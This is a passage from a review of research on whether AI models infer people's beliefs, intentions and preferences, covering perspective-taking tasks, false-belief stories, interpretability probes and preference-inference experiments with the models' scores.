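Newer models do worse than the results with photographs suggest when they have to explain people's behaviour in their own words. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models, including several from the autumn of 2026, on 522 questions about pictures and videos of real situations. In one, a person runs after a bus and then stops, and the model has to infer why. People answered 93.1 per cent correctly. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6 per cent correctly, but only 6.6 per cent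 when the researchers removed the pictures, so it could rarely guess the answer from the wording alone.

Questions about social understanding were the hardest kind for 21 of the 25 models. GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 per cent on them, while people scored 89.1. Guo and colleagues report separate scores for questions about what somebody intends or believes. On these, GPT-6 Astra scored 45 per cent at its highest reasoning effort, up from 31 at medium, so deliberation seemed to help it. More effort made little difference to Claude Opus 5.5, which stayed between 25 and 27 per cent, or to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which went from 37 to 35.

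These models are far behind people, even though GPT-4o nearly matched people in 2024. The format must be part of the reason, because a multiple-choice question can sometimes be answered by ruling out the implausible options. Guo and colleagues also required an answer to satisfy every point on a checklist, and their reviewers rejected about 85 per cent of the proposed questions, often because a viewer could answer them by recognising what was in the picture. This would have removed many questions that can be solved by association. Models evidently still have difficulty inferring intentions in familiar surroundings when the scene has no stock interpretation.

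Most of the model's failures on questions about intentions and beliefs began with misreading the scene, before any reasoning about the mind. In 39 per cent of the failures, the model missed a decisive visual cue, and in 22 per cent it misidentified a person, an object or someone's role. Another 12 per cent came from misreading movement or the sequence of events. Only 23 per cent were mistakes about the intention itself. A low score may therefore not reflect poor reasoning about intentions, since a person who did not see the bus driver wave would also misread the runner's intention.

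Models also did better when they had tools for inspecting the images or received more video frames. Guo and colleagues gave some models such tools for the pictures and videos in a subset of the questions. Claude Opus 5 gained 18 percentage points on the social questions, and Claude Fable 5.1 gained 22. On the videos, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 17.9 points when it received up to 500 frames instead of 10. This result suggests that Zhang and colleagues' nine models, which had only sixteen small stills of each clip, would have done better with more.

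The nine models are also no longer the latest. Claude Opus 4.8, the successor to the Opus model that Zhang and colleagues tested, scored 14.2 per cent on Guo and colleagues' social questions, and Opus 5.5 scored 34.8 per cent. Nobody seems to have tested the newer models on the triangles, but they have probably improved there too.

The people in the videos never told anyone what they wanted, so even a perfect score on these questions would show only that a model attributes the same mental states to them as human observers would. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the scores on intentions and beliefs as measuring agreement with their annotators, and warn that a fairly uniform group of annotators can agree on an interpretation that others would not share.

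### What someone else can see

An observer who wants to infer a person's goals from her actions often has to know what she can see. If a kettle hides a blue cup from a woman, her reaching for a red cup is no evidence that she prefers the red one.

Psychologists distinguish two levels of visual perspective-taking. The first is recognising that another person sees different things, such as only one of two cups. The second is working out how the same things look from that person's position. Gao and colleagues tested the second level by adapting Piaget's Three Mountain Task, in which a child looks at a model of three mountains and picks the photograph that shows another person's view. Children reliably succeed at about age seven or eight. The adapted task replaced the mountains with groups of drink cans and the person with a doll. None of the 37 models tested did better than chance, and larger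 models did no better than small ones.

Gao and colleagues' models scored well below chance, apparently because they kept choosing their own view, as four-year-olds do. Models that could not interpret the pictures would have scored at about chance. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, found the same error in a simpler test with no three-dimensional scene. The model has to work out how a string of characters looks to someone on the opposite side, which means rotating the string by 180 degrees. Most of the 103 models scored below chance, and about three-quarters of their errors reproduced the camera's view.

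Wang, Li and colleagues then tested the parts of the task separately. The models did well on theory-of-mind questions and better than chance at rotating shapes, but failed when they had to do both at once. Rotation may still be a weak point. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12, and all the models were close to guessing when they had to match a shape to its rotated version and not its mirror image. The benchmark's theory-of-mind task covers beliefs and emotions in illustrated stories, so it does not measure whether models read goals from movement.

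The first level requires no rotation, and models are much better at it, but they often fail to use the result. Zhang and colleagues showed this in the other half of their study, using a version of the Director Task. Three coloured blocks of different sizes stand on a table, and a partition hides one of them from a figure on the far side, called the director. The director asks for the largest block to be moved. If the partition hides the largest block, the director must mean the larger of the two it can see.

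For each scene, Zhang and colleagues asked the model which blocks the director can see and, separately, which block to move. In a third version, the model had to list the blocks the director can see before choosing one to move. The table gives the number of correct answers for twelve scenes.

| Model | Which blocks the director sees | Which block to move | Which block to move, after listing what the director sees |
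|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All nine | 71.3% | 12.0% | 59.3% |

When the models had to choose a block straight away, they chose the one hidden from the director 77.8 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that seven of the nine models could see the blocks and understood words like "largest" by removing the partition, or by moving the director to the model's side of the table. Each of the seven then got at least eleven of the twelve scenes right. In both versions the right answer is the block that looks largest to the model, so a model could pass by ignoring the director. The models most likely failed the original task because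 they ignored the director.

Adults make this mistake too. In earlier studies, typical adults answered correctly about what the director sees more often than they acted correctly, by about 44 percentage points. For children aged seven to nine, the difference was about 72 points. The models' average difference was 59 points, the same as for teenagers, but individually the models were unlike people. Eight of them almost never chose the right block, and one always did. Kimi K2.6's difference of 42 points was close to the adults' only because it also did badly on the easier question of what the director sees.

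Zhang and colleagues rely on this difference for their main conclusion, that no model consistently resembles one group of adults. By their calculation, eight of the nine models are closest to typical adults on the Director Task and to autistic adults on the triangles. Gemini 3.0 Pro, which made no mistakes with the blocks, counts as closest to autistic adults on both, because its difference of zero is nearer to the autistic adults' 34 points than to the typical adults' 44. These labels mean very little, but the scores themselves support a simpler version of the conclusion, that a model's performance on one test of theory of mind is a poor guide to its performance on another. Gemini 3.5 Flash came closest to typical adults on the triangles but never chose the right block unprompted, whereas Gemini 3.0 Pro was perfect with the blocks but well below the adults on the triangles.

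Listing what the director sees corrected all or nearly all of the errors in several models, which suggests that they had the relevant ability but did not apply it without a cue. Li, Gao and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind. They tried ten additions to the question, and the most helpful, a short description of the concept being tested, raised accuracy by more than six per cent. But listing what the director sees did not help GPT-5.4, and its benefit was fragile in at least one other case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made ten correct choices after this cue, but only five when Zhang and colleagues added a fourth block to the table.

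## Do language models track beliefs in text, and what inside them does the work?

Most tests of whether language models track beliefs use text, because a model cannot fail by misreading a picture when a written story states who was in the room and what moved. Many of these tests are false-belief tasks. In the best-known story, from the 1980s, Sally puts her marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is out of the room.

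A reader who considers only where the marble is will expect Sally to look in the box when she returns, but the correct answer is the basket. Researchers also need a version in which Sally watches the move, because a reader who always chose the original place would pass every false-belief story without tracking what Sally believes.

### The transparent bag

Kosinski used stories of this kind to argue that theory of mind had emerged in language models. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new ones, so that the models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

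In 2023, Tomer Ullman responded by slightly changing such stories. In one standard version, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and a reader should expect her to believe that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original, still treated her as believing that the bag contained chocolate, apparently because it had learned how such stories usually go.

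Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared models with people on a wide range of tests. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) note in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* that adults also sometimes fail altered versions of such tests. A few failures therefore do not prove that a model lacks the ability. But models failed very often on stories generated by Sclar and colleagues (2025), in which characters come and go, talk to each other and move things. GPT-4o answered 9 per cent correctly and Llama-3.1-70B none. These scores describe the worst case, since the researchers selected stories that were hard for models.

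### Reasoning models and familiar plots

Reasoning at length before answering has made newer models more reliable. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote fourteen new stories for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), using seven kinds of alteration, because recent models might have been trained on Ullman's examples. On five of the seven kinds, Claude got full marks and GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini got between 85 and 90 per cent. With its reasoning turned off, Claude got 70 per cent. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the label, and corrected itself only when the researchers asked why.

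On the other two kinds, GPT-5 earned half marks for two stories, and all the other answers were wrong. In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. Adu would presumably see the flower as soon as he came in, because it is in plain view, but Claude expected him to look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that models fail here because they cannot picture the scene. A simpler explanation is that Claude seems to have relied on a familiar pattern, since its reasoning described the story as a classic false-belief task and then gave the standard answer to that task.

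Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) found more evidence of this habit in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*. They tested models on reworded stories about false and true beliefs. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | False belief | True belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 76.0 | 58.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 |
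| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 |

At high reasoning effort, o3-mini got almost every false-belief story right, but its average across false-belief and true-belief stories stayed at 64 per cent. The extra reasoning had only made it more likely to answer that a character was mistaken. Li and colleagues' transformer had the opposite bias, predicting that agents would know where an object was whether or not they had seen it move. Some of the errors may come from the rewording, which made the events in each story less clear.

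Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4o with a procedure modelled on inverse planning. The model generates four guesses about what a character is thinking and rates how likely each makes the character's next action. It gives more weight to the guesses that better predict the action, and updates them as the story continues. With this procedure, GPT-4o scored 84.5 per cent on false beliefs and 67.5 per cent on true ones, both higher than with step-by-step reasoning alone.

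Models can also do better than people when they have to act on beliefs. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can plan actions that lead others to believe something. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, people about 55 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 34 per cent. The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably better.

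### Mary and the mouldy chips

Knowing what somebody believes is useful only if one takes it into account when predicting or judging her actions. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) reports that GPT-4 often failed to do this when choosing an action in a story about a false belief. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested the steps separately in *SimpleToM*, using 1,147 two-sentence stories from everyday life. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. A model has to answer three questions:

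- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- She paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "notices", so the model has to infer that nobody can see into a closed can. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human reviewers all judged sound. They tested 21 models, and the table gives accuracy in per cent for eight. Guessing would score 50.

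| Model | Awareness | Action | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Nearly all of these models correctly answered that Mary was unaware of the mould, yet most then judged her as if she had known. Their scores on the last question are too far below 50 per cent to be the result of guessing. People who answered the same questions about 50 of the stories were much more consistent.

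A model could take the last question to mean "Is it a good idea to buy mouldy chips?", but when Gu and colleagues tried several other wordings, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed below 30 per cent on all of them. Questions about Mary's next action do not have this ambiguity, and GPT-5 still got more than a third of them wrong.

Gu and colleagues also tried to help the same three models with different prompts. Each cell gives the accuracy for action, then for judgement.

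| Help | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 / 15.3 | 58.2 / 10.0 | 67.0 / 24.9 |
| Told to think step by step | 62.8 / 39.2 | 57.2 / 35.2 | 77.2 / 39.4 |
| Reminded of its answer about awareness | 82.8 / 42.2 | 89.5 / 25.8 | 96.9 / 84.1 |
| Told to think step by step about what each person is aware of | 87.4 / 86.7 | 87.5 / 79.9 | 92.7 / 77.8 |
| Both the reminder and the specific instruction | 93.5 / 94.7 | 94.9 / 90.7 | 96.9 / 96.5 |

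Reasoning helped much more when the prompt specified what to reason about. In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. Thinking step by step, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance, because its reasoning left out whether the neighbour knew about the snake. More reasoning also did little for o1, which gained about one percentage point on each of the last two questions at its highest reasoning effort. In the Director Task, several vision-language models also needed a prompt that specified what to reason about.

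This failure could badly mislead a system that learns preferences from behaviour. If the system assumes Mary knows about the mould and then sees her buy the can, it will conclude that she doesn't mind mouldy chips.

### Reading beliefs from a model's activations

Researchers can also look for beliefs inside a model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. In probing, researchers record the activations for many stories, train a simple classifier to use them to predict, for example, whether Sally believes the marble is in the basket, and then test the classifier on new stories.

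*Agentic Large Language Models* summarises work by Zhu and colleagues (2024), who probed two models with seven billion parameters each. The activations of the models' attention heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, revealed both what a story's main character believed and what was true in the story. When the researchers altered these activations based on what the probes had found, the models' answers changed, even on tasks the probes had not been trained for.

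In a study separate from their work on IRENE, Bortoletto and colleagues found that probes for characters' beliefs were more accurate in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. According to a survey in Alon and colleagues' workshop proceedings, even a model with 70 million parameters accurately represented what was true in the story. But the representations of what a character believed changed when the researchers reworded the prompt in ways that should not matter. This could help explain why small changes to a story affect the models' answers.

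A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) give an example in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. They gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In one model, a probe at the colour words classified each colour as Anna's belief or reality with perfect accuracy. Yet the component at those words that controlled the model's answer about Anna's belief controlled its answer about reality almost as strongly. The component stored a colour without marking it as belief or reality, and the model selected between the two elsewhere.

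### Changing the activations

To find out which parts of a model determine this choice, researchers have to change its activations and see how the answer changes. In a typical causal intervention, they run the model on two texts and copy some activations from one run into the other.

Steele and colleagues asked a model about the real colour of a cup, which was red, although Anna believed it was blue. At the last word of the question, they inserted a small component taken from a text about someone's belief about a different object in a different colour. The model then answered blue every time, rather than red or the colour from the other text, so the component must have carried something like an instruction to consult the belief. Removing the matching component from one model, OLMo-2-7B, reduced its accuracy on questions about beliefs from 96 per cent to zero, while removing a random component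 had almost no effect. The model therefore uses this component even without intervention.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how a model finds the content of a character's belief. In their main experiments, they gave Llama-3-70B stories in which, for example, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and asked it what Carla believes is in hers.

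According to Prakash and colleagues, the model labels each character, container and drink as first or second in order of appearance. It attaches the labels for Bob and his container to the word "beer", and those for Carla and hers to "coffee". When asked about Carla and her container, the model uses their labels to find the label of the right drink, "second". It then uses that label to find the word "coffee". They call each of these retrievals a lookback.

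To test this account, they wrote a second story with different drinks and the order reversed, so that the correct answer, tea, came first. They then copied the activations at the end of the second prompt into the model's run on the first. When they copied from a late layer, the model answered "tea", because it had already retrieved the word by that layer. When they copied from a middle layer, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Beer is the first drink in the original story, so this is the answer we should expect if the middle layers hold only the label "first". This result would be hard to explain if the model were merely associating Carla with a likely drink.

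If the story adds that one character can see what another does, the model uses a further lookback to add the second character's actions to what the first one knows. Each experiment used 80 examples that the model had answered correctly, so the mechanism explains its successes but not its mistakes. No character in these stories has a belief that becomes outdated, and a model would need much the same process to remember who owns which umbrella. However, Prakash and colleagues found that the mechanism generalised to an existing set of stories in which events change the situation.

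### Outdated photographs and Python lists

Sahin and colleagues tested whether language models have a mechanism specifically for beliefs. Photographs can go out of date just as beliefs can. If Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, someone photographs it there, and it then moves to Juniper Lane, Alice still believes it is on Elm Avenue and the photograph still shows it there. Similarly, if a program in the programming language Python copies a list and then changes the original, the copy keeps the old value. If the program instead gives the same list a second name, the value changes under both names.

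The researchers mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 48 layers. Attention heads around layers 29 to 35 affected its answer depending on whether the belief was out of date, and a largely separate group in later layers retrieved the answer. Mostly the same heads were important for photographs and Python code. Across all heads, the effects of changing whether something was out of date correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and 0.90 between beliefs and code.

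They then calculated how the activity of 22 of the earlier heads differed between outdated and up-to-date photographs, and added this difference while the model answered questions about beliefs. This pushed the model towards the other answer by 23.2 units, slightly more than the 20.9 produced by the difference taken from belief stories. The difference taken from Python code pushed it by 15.6. The influence was weaker in the other direction. The difference from belief stories had 68 per cent of the effect that the photograph difference had on questions about photographs, and 36 per cent of the effect that the code difference had on code.

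The model's process may therefore differ from the human one. In brain scans, the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Many neuroscientists conclude that people have brain mechanisms specialised for thinking about minds, though some studies question this. Sahin and colleagues do not rule out that the model also has parts specialised for beliefs. Their stories followed only three simple patterns, and they have not tested whether the same heads matter in complicated stories like those of Sclar and colleagues.

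These experiments also leave out desires. A mechanism that detects outdated information could let a model infer that Alice will drive to Elm Avenue if she wants tacos, but not whether she wants them.

### What language alone can teach

Models seem to acquire these mechanisms just by learning to predict text. *Mechanist* (2026), which presents an AI system for this kind of research, traces how "belief heads" form in Pythia-1B, a small model whose developers released versions from throughout its training. The effect of disabling these heads changed along with the model's ability to distinguish beliefs from facts.

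Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) asked how far such learning could explain the human ability. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, they gave 192 short passages to 41 models whose parameters are public. Each passage stops just before a location, as in "John thinks the book is in the …", and the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible endings:

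log odds = log P(original place) − log P(new place)

This number should be positive if John missed the move and negative if he saw it. Only 14 of the 41 models produced numbers that reliably depended on what he had seen. The best models were right 74.5 per cent of the time and the average model 56.4 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. Most of these models are small by current standards, and none could reason before answering, so the scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do.

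The wording of the passage also mattered. Both people and models were more likely to choose the original place after "John thinks the book is in the …" than after "John looks for the book in the …". People often use "thinks" when somebody may be wrong, so a reader could learn this association from language alone. The wording affected people about as much as it affected the average model, but what John had seen affected people more than it affected any model. Trott and colleagues conclude that exposure to language could explain the effect of the wording but not all of the effect of what John had seen, especially since the models were trained on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime.

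Dhole (2026) tested two small models with much less training, on about 10 million and 100 million words that included speech to children. *BabyReasoningBench* turns 19 experiments from developmental psychology into multiple-choice questions. Four of the tasks concern false beliefs, and each has eleven questions.

| Task | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Sally and Anne | 7 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
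| Object moved while a character is away | 4 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Mixed false-belief stories | 7 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Which action would be surprising, given the belief | 9 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

The model with more training did at least as well on every task, which might mean it had begun to learn about beliefs. But if each question had two options, a model that guessed would get at least seven of eleven right about a quarter of the time. The eleven questions in each task are also variants of a single original, so a preference for a particular word could affect all of them. Something like this probably explains why the smaller model got nine of eleven questions right on a task about causes while the larger one got two. Dhole describes the models' grasp of belief as fragile rather than absent, but with so few questions it's hard to be sure they had any.

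## Do language models infer goals and preferences from actions as people do?

A language model that keeps track of what Alice believes about a food truck still has to work out from her actions what she wants to eat. To judge whether models do this as people do, we need to know how people do it. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, asked 85 students to rank 47 choices between bags of candy by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked a candy called X, which was in every chosen bag. Someone who takes a bag with only X over a bag of four other candies probably likes X a lot, but someone who takes X and three other candies over a single candy may just want more candy. About half the students judged the same choices with electric shocks in place of candy.

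Jern and colleagues compared these orderings with those of an inverse-planning model. The model applies the Boltzmann rule with a β of 1 and adds up the value of everything in a bag. They did not fit any of its parameters to the students' answers. Its ordering correlated with the students' average ordering at 0.98 for candy and 0.90 for shocks.

To make these judgements, an observer has to consider how likely the choice was for someone who didn't particularly like X. Suppose each candy has a 40 per cent chance of being worth 2 to the chooser, and is otherwise worth 1. If she picks X over one other candy, the probability that X is worth 2 rises to 51 per cent. If she picks it over two others, it rises to 56 per cent. Yet someone whose favourite is X is less likely to pick it from three candies than from two, because there are more other candies she might pick. An observer who considered only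 how likely someone who likes X is to pick it would therefore rank these two choices in the wrong order. A model that made this mistake had a correlation of −0.51 with the students' ordering.

The fit was weaker for shocks partly because the students agreed less with each other. A rule based on one feature, such as the number of shocks in the chosen set, matched 21 of the 39 students in the analysis at least as well as the inverse-planning model. The best feature varied from student to student.

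People also don't expect others to choose perfectly. If they did, they would learn nothing from watching someone make the same choice again. But in another of the experiments, 30 people judged a repeated choice to be stronger evidence of a preference than a single one. They apparently expected the chooser to be fairly reliable but to act occasionally on impulse or for hidden reasons. Because the choosers were hypothetical, these experiments can show whether a model agrees with people, but not whether its inferences are correct.

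### The same assumption in both directions

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave five language models the same 47 choices. They also tested the opposite direction by having the models predict what people would choose.

The prediction task used 9,831 pairs of gambles from an existing dataset, each answered by at least 15 people. A typical problem might offer a sure $5 or a 50% chance of $12. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The gamble here has an expected value of $6, so someone who maximised expected value would take it. For the inference task, the models compared the 47 choices two at a time, in 1,081 comparisons, and Liu and colleagues combined the answers into a ranking. The table gives correlations for models that reasoned step by step.

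| Model | Predicted gambles and people's actual choices | Predicted gambles and highest expected value | Inferences and people's inferences, candy | Inferences and people's inferences, shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

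GPT-4o predicted that people would maximise expected value far more consistently than they do. People's actual choices correlated with the highest expected value at only 0.48. But when GPT-4o inferred preferences from people's choices, its inferences were almost exactly the same as those other people made.

Both results could come from assuming that people usually take the better option. An observer who assumes this will infer, as the students did, that someone who gives up four candies for X must like X. When predicting a gamble, the same observer will work out which option is better and expect people to take it, but real people often don't. The assumption would therefore lead the model to agree with human observers, who make a similar assumption about each other, and to mispredict what people actually choose.

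Reasoning mainly strengthened the assumption that people choose rationally. Without it, GPT-4-Turbo's predictions correlated at 0.60 with people's choices and 0.41 with expected value, and the model seemed to ignore the probabilities altogether in some problems. With reasoning, the correlation with people's choices rose only to 0.64, while the correlation with expected value rose to 0.93. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead of people, its predictions became less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

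Liu and colleagues suggest that models may learn to overestimate how rational people are from text that writers and editors have cleared of mistakes. They also point out that researchers often judge simulated people by whether they seem lifelike, but judges who expect others to be rational may find an overly rational simulation convincing.

However, expected value is a narrow definition of rationality. Someone who takes the sure $5 may have miscalculated, or she may dislike risk and have chosen what she prefers. The data cannot distinguish these explanations, for much the same reason that behaviour alone cannot distinguish the effects of a person's planner from those of her reward. GPT-4o's predictions are inaccurate either way, but people's departures from them may not all be errors.

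The study also compared the models' predictions with people's actual choices rather than with people's predictions of others' choices. Jern and colleagues' observers judged choices about candy and shocks, not gambles, and allowed for some unreliability in those choices. We therefore can't tell whether GPT-4o overestimates people's rationality about gambles more than people do.

The agreement on inferences is more secure, although the models may have read about the original experiment. The researchers shuffled the items and split the task into pairs, so a model could not just repeat a published ordering. It could still have learned the theory behind the experiment, but that would not easily explain the results for shocks, where GPT-4o's ordering correlated at 0.87 with people's and at only 0.74 with the best rational model's. GPT-4o tended to deviate from the rational model in the same ways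 people did, perhaps because it had learned some of the same rules of thumb.

Developers may therefore have to choose between models that meet people's expectations and models that behave as people do. Liu and colleagues propose training separate models for the two aims. They suspect that learning from people's ratings favours the first, since raters reward what they expect, while imitating human writing favours the second.

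### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated this two-way comparison on current models. Most recent studies have models make their own choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering maximise expected gains by default. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models with experiments that economists and psychologists designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs.

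These findings may conflict on preferences, or they may differ because one study varied whether the models reasoned and the other varied their size and version. Neither study establishes how the models predict people will behave. A model could maximise its own gains while predicting that people will not, just as a person can be overconfident and still notice overconfidence in others.

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) is somewhat closer to the question because it used language models in place of the human participants in experiments on managing business operations. The models appeared more rational than people on average, but one task complicates this finding. In that task, participants forecast a changing quantity and decided how much to adjust each forecast after a surprise, from 0 (ignore it) to 1 (adjust fully).

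| | Best adjustment | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable conditions | 0 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Unstable conditions | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.33 |

GPT-4 reacted less than people in both stable and unstable conditions. This put it closer than people to the best adjustment in stable conditions but much further from it in unstable ones. A model can therefore misrepresent people without making them seem too rational.

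### Recognising the goal of a long plan

Choosing a bag of candy reveals a preference in a single step, but many goals become clear only over a series of actions. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on identifying such goals without examples or extra training. Each problem gives the model the rules of a small world, its starting state, a list of possible goals and an agent's actions in order, with some missing. The model returns the goal or goals it rates most likely.

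The problems come from four standard domains in automated planning research. Blocks World, in which an agent stacks blocks, has about 20 possible goals. Campus is much simpler, with two. Driverlog, in which drivers and trucks deliver packages, has about seven, as does Dock-Worker Robots, where plans average 52 actions.

Gusmão and colleagues compared the models with an existing program that uses landmarks, actions that every plan for a particular goal has to include. The program ranks goals by the share of their landmarks that appear among the observed actions. The table gives percentage accuracy over all four domains.

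| Share of actions seen | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 45 | 59 | 69 | 87 | 99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67 | 69 | 77 | 86 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 37 | 45 | 55 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 32 | 36 | 38 | 45 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 25 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, scores higher than the program when few actions are visible, but it also returns more goals, and an answer counts as correct if the true goal is anywhere among them. With 10 per cent of the actions visible, GPT-OSS returned 4.9 goals on average, against the program's 1.3. On a measure that penalises long lists, the program leads by 39 per cent to 28. GPT-4o's perfect score on Campus is even less informative, because with 10 per cent of the actions visible it returned an average of 1.9 of the two possible goals.

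GPT-4o was no more accurate when it saw the whole plan than when it saw a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on general knowledge of which goals are likely and failed to use the evidence. Its written explanations often contradicted its scores. For instance, it would name a block as important and then ignore it when scoring. GPT-5.4 did use additional evidence, but it tended to narrow its options too early. Its accuracy fell when the share of the plan it saw rose from 10 to 30 per cent, probably because it shortened its list from 4.6 goals to 2.0 and often dropped the right one.

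Surprisingly, GPT-OSS, a small open model, did better than GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time. The amount of reasoning may explain the difference. The instructions required scores before any explanation, so a model that didn't reason privately had to answer at once. GPT-OSS generated about 6,800 to 11,200 tokens (words or word fragments) per problem, while GPT-5.4 generated only about 1,200. Length alone was not enough, since Qwen generated even more and often returned nothing. Still, the result is weak evidence about what GPT-5.4 could do with more reasoning.

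The study had no human participants, so we don't know whether people would find the same problems hard or make the same mistakes. The problems also don't require an observer to judge competence. Every agent carries out a plan that achieves its goal, so the observer never has to decide whether an agent meant to build a different tower and failed.

### Who has the odd word?

Agents also reveal their aims through what they say. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (Quan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game for six language-model players. Five receive the same word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, receives a related one, such as "apple". None of the players, including the spy, knows who the spy is. They take turns describing their word truthfully in one sentence, then vote someone out. The spy wins if it survives until two players are left or if the votes keep ending in ties.

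Quan and colleagues used GPT-4o and three other older models to compare three kinds of player in a tournament where each kind played against the others. The simplest described its word and voted without first working out anyone's role, and it won 9.58 per cent of its games as a spy. The second estimated every player's role, including its own, before acting, and won 13.75 per cent. The most elaborate also used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical arguments, to test whether the descriptions fitted its word, and won 17.08 per cent.

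If players voted at random and never tied, the spy would reach the last two in a third of games, so the other players were clearly detecting spies better than chance. The evidence that estimating roles helps a spy is weaker. Each kind of player had 240 games, so the percentages correspond to 23, 33 and 41 wins. The gap between the simplest and the most elaborate player is unlikely to be luck, but the eight extra wins from adding the theorem prover could be luck.

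"Intention" here also means only a player's role, which depends on the word the player received. A model can often identify the role by noticing that one description fits bananas less well than the others, so the game barely tests whether the model could infer what somebody wants. No people played, so the game provides no comparison with human judgement.

### Dividing the work

Inverse planning handles evidence systematically, but someone has to list the possible goals and actions first, which is hard outside a laboratory. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) uses language models to generate alternatives to what people did. For example, when Alice and Bob share one burrito at a food truck, what an onlooker concludes about them depends on what else they could have done. *From Weights to Words* (2026) reports that language models can give reasonable explanations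 for a person's choice, and uses such explanations to improve preference learning in two experiments, on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people in each.

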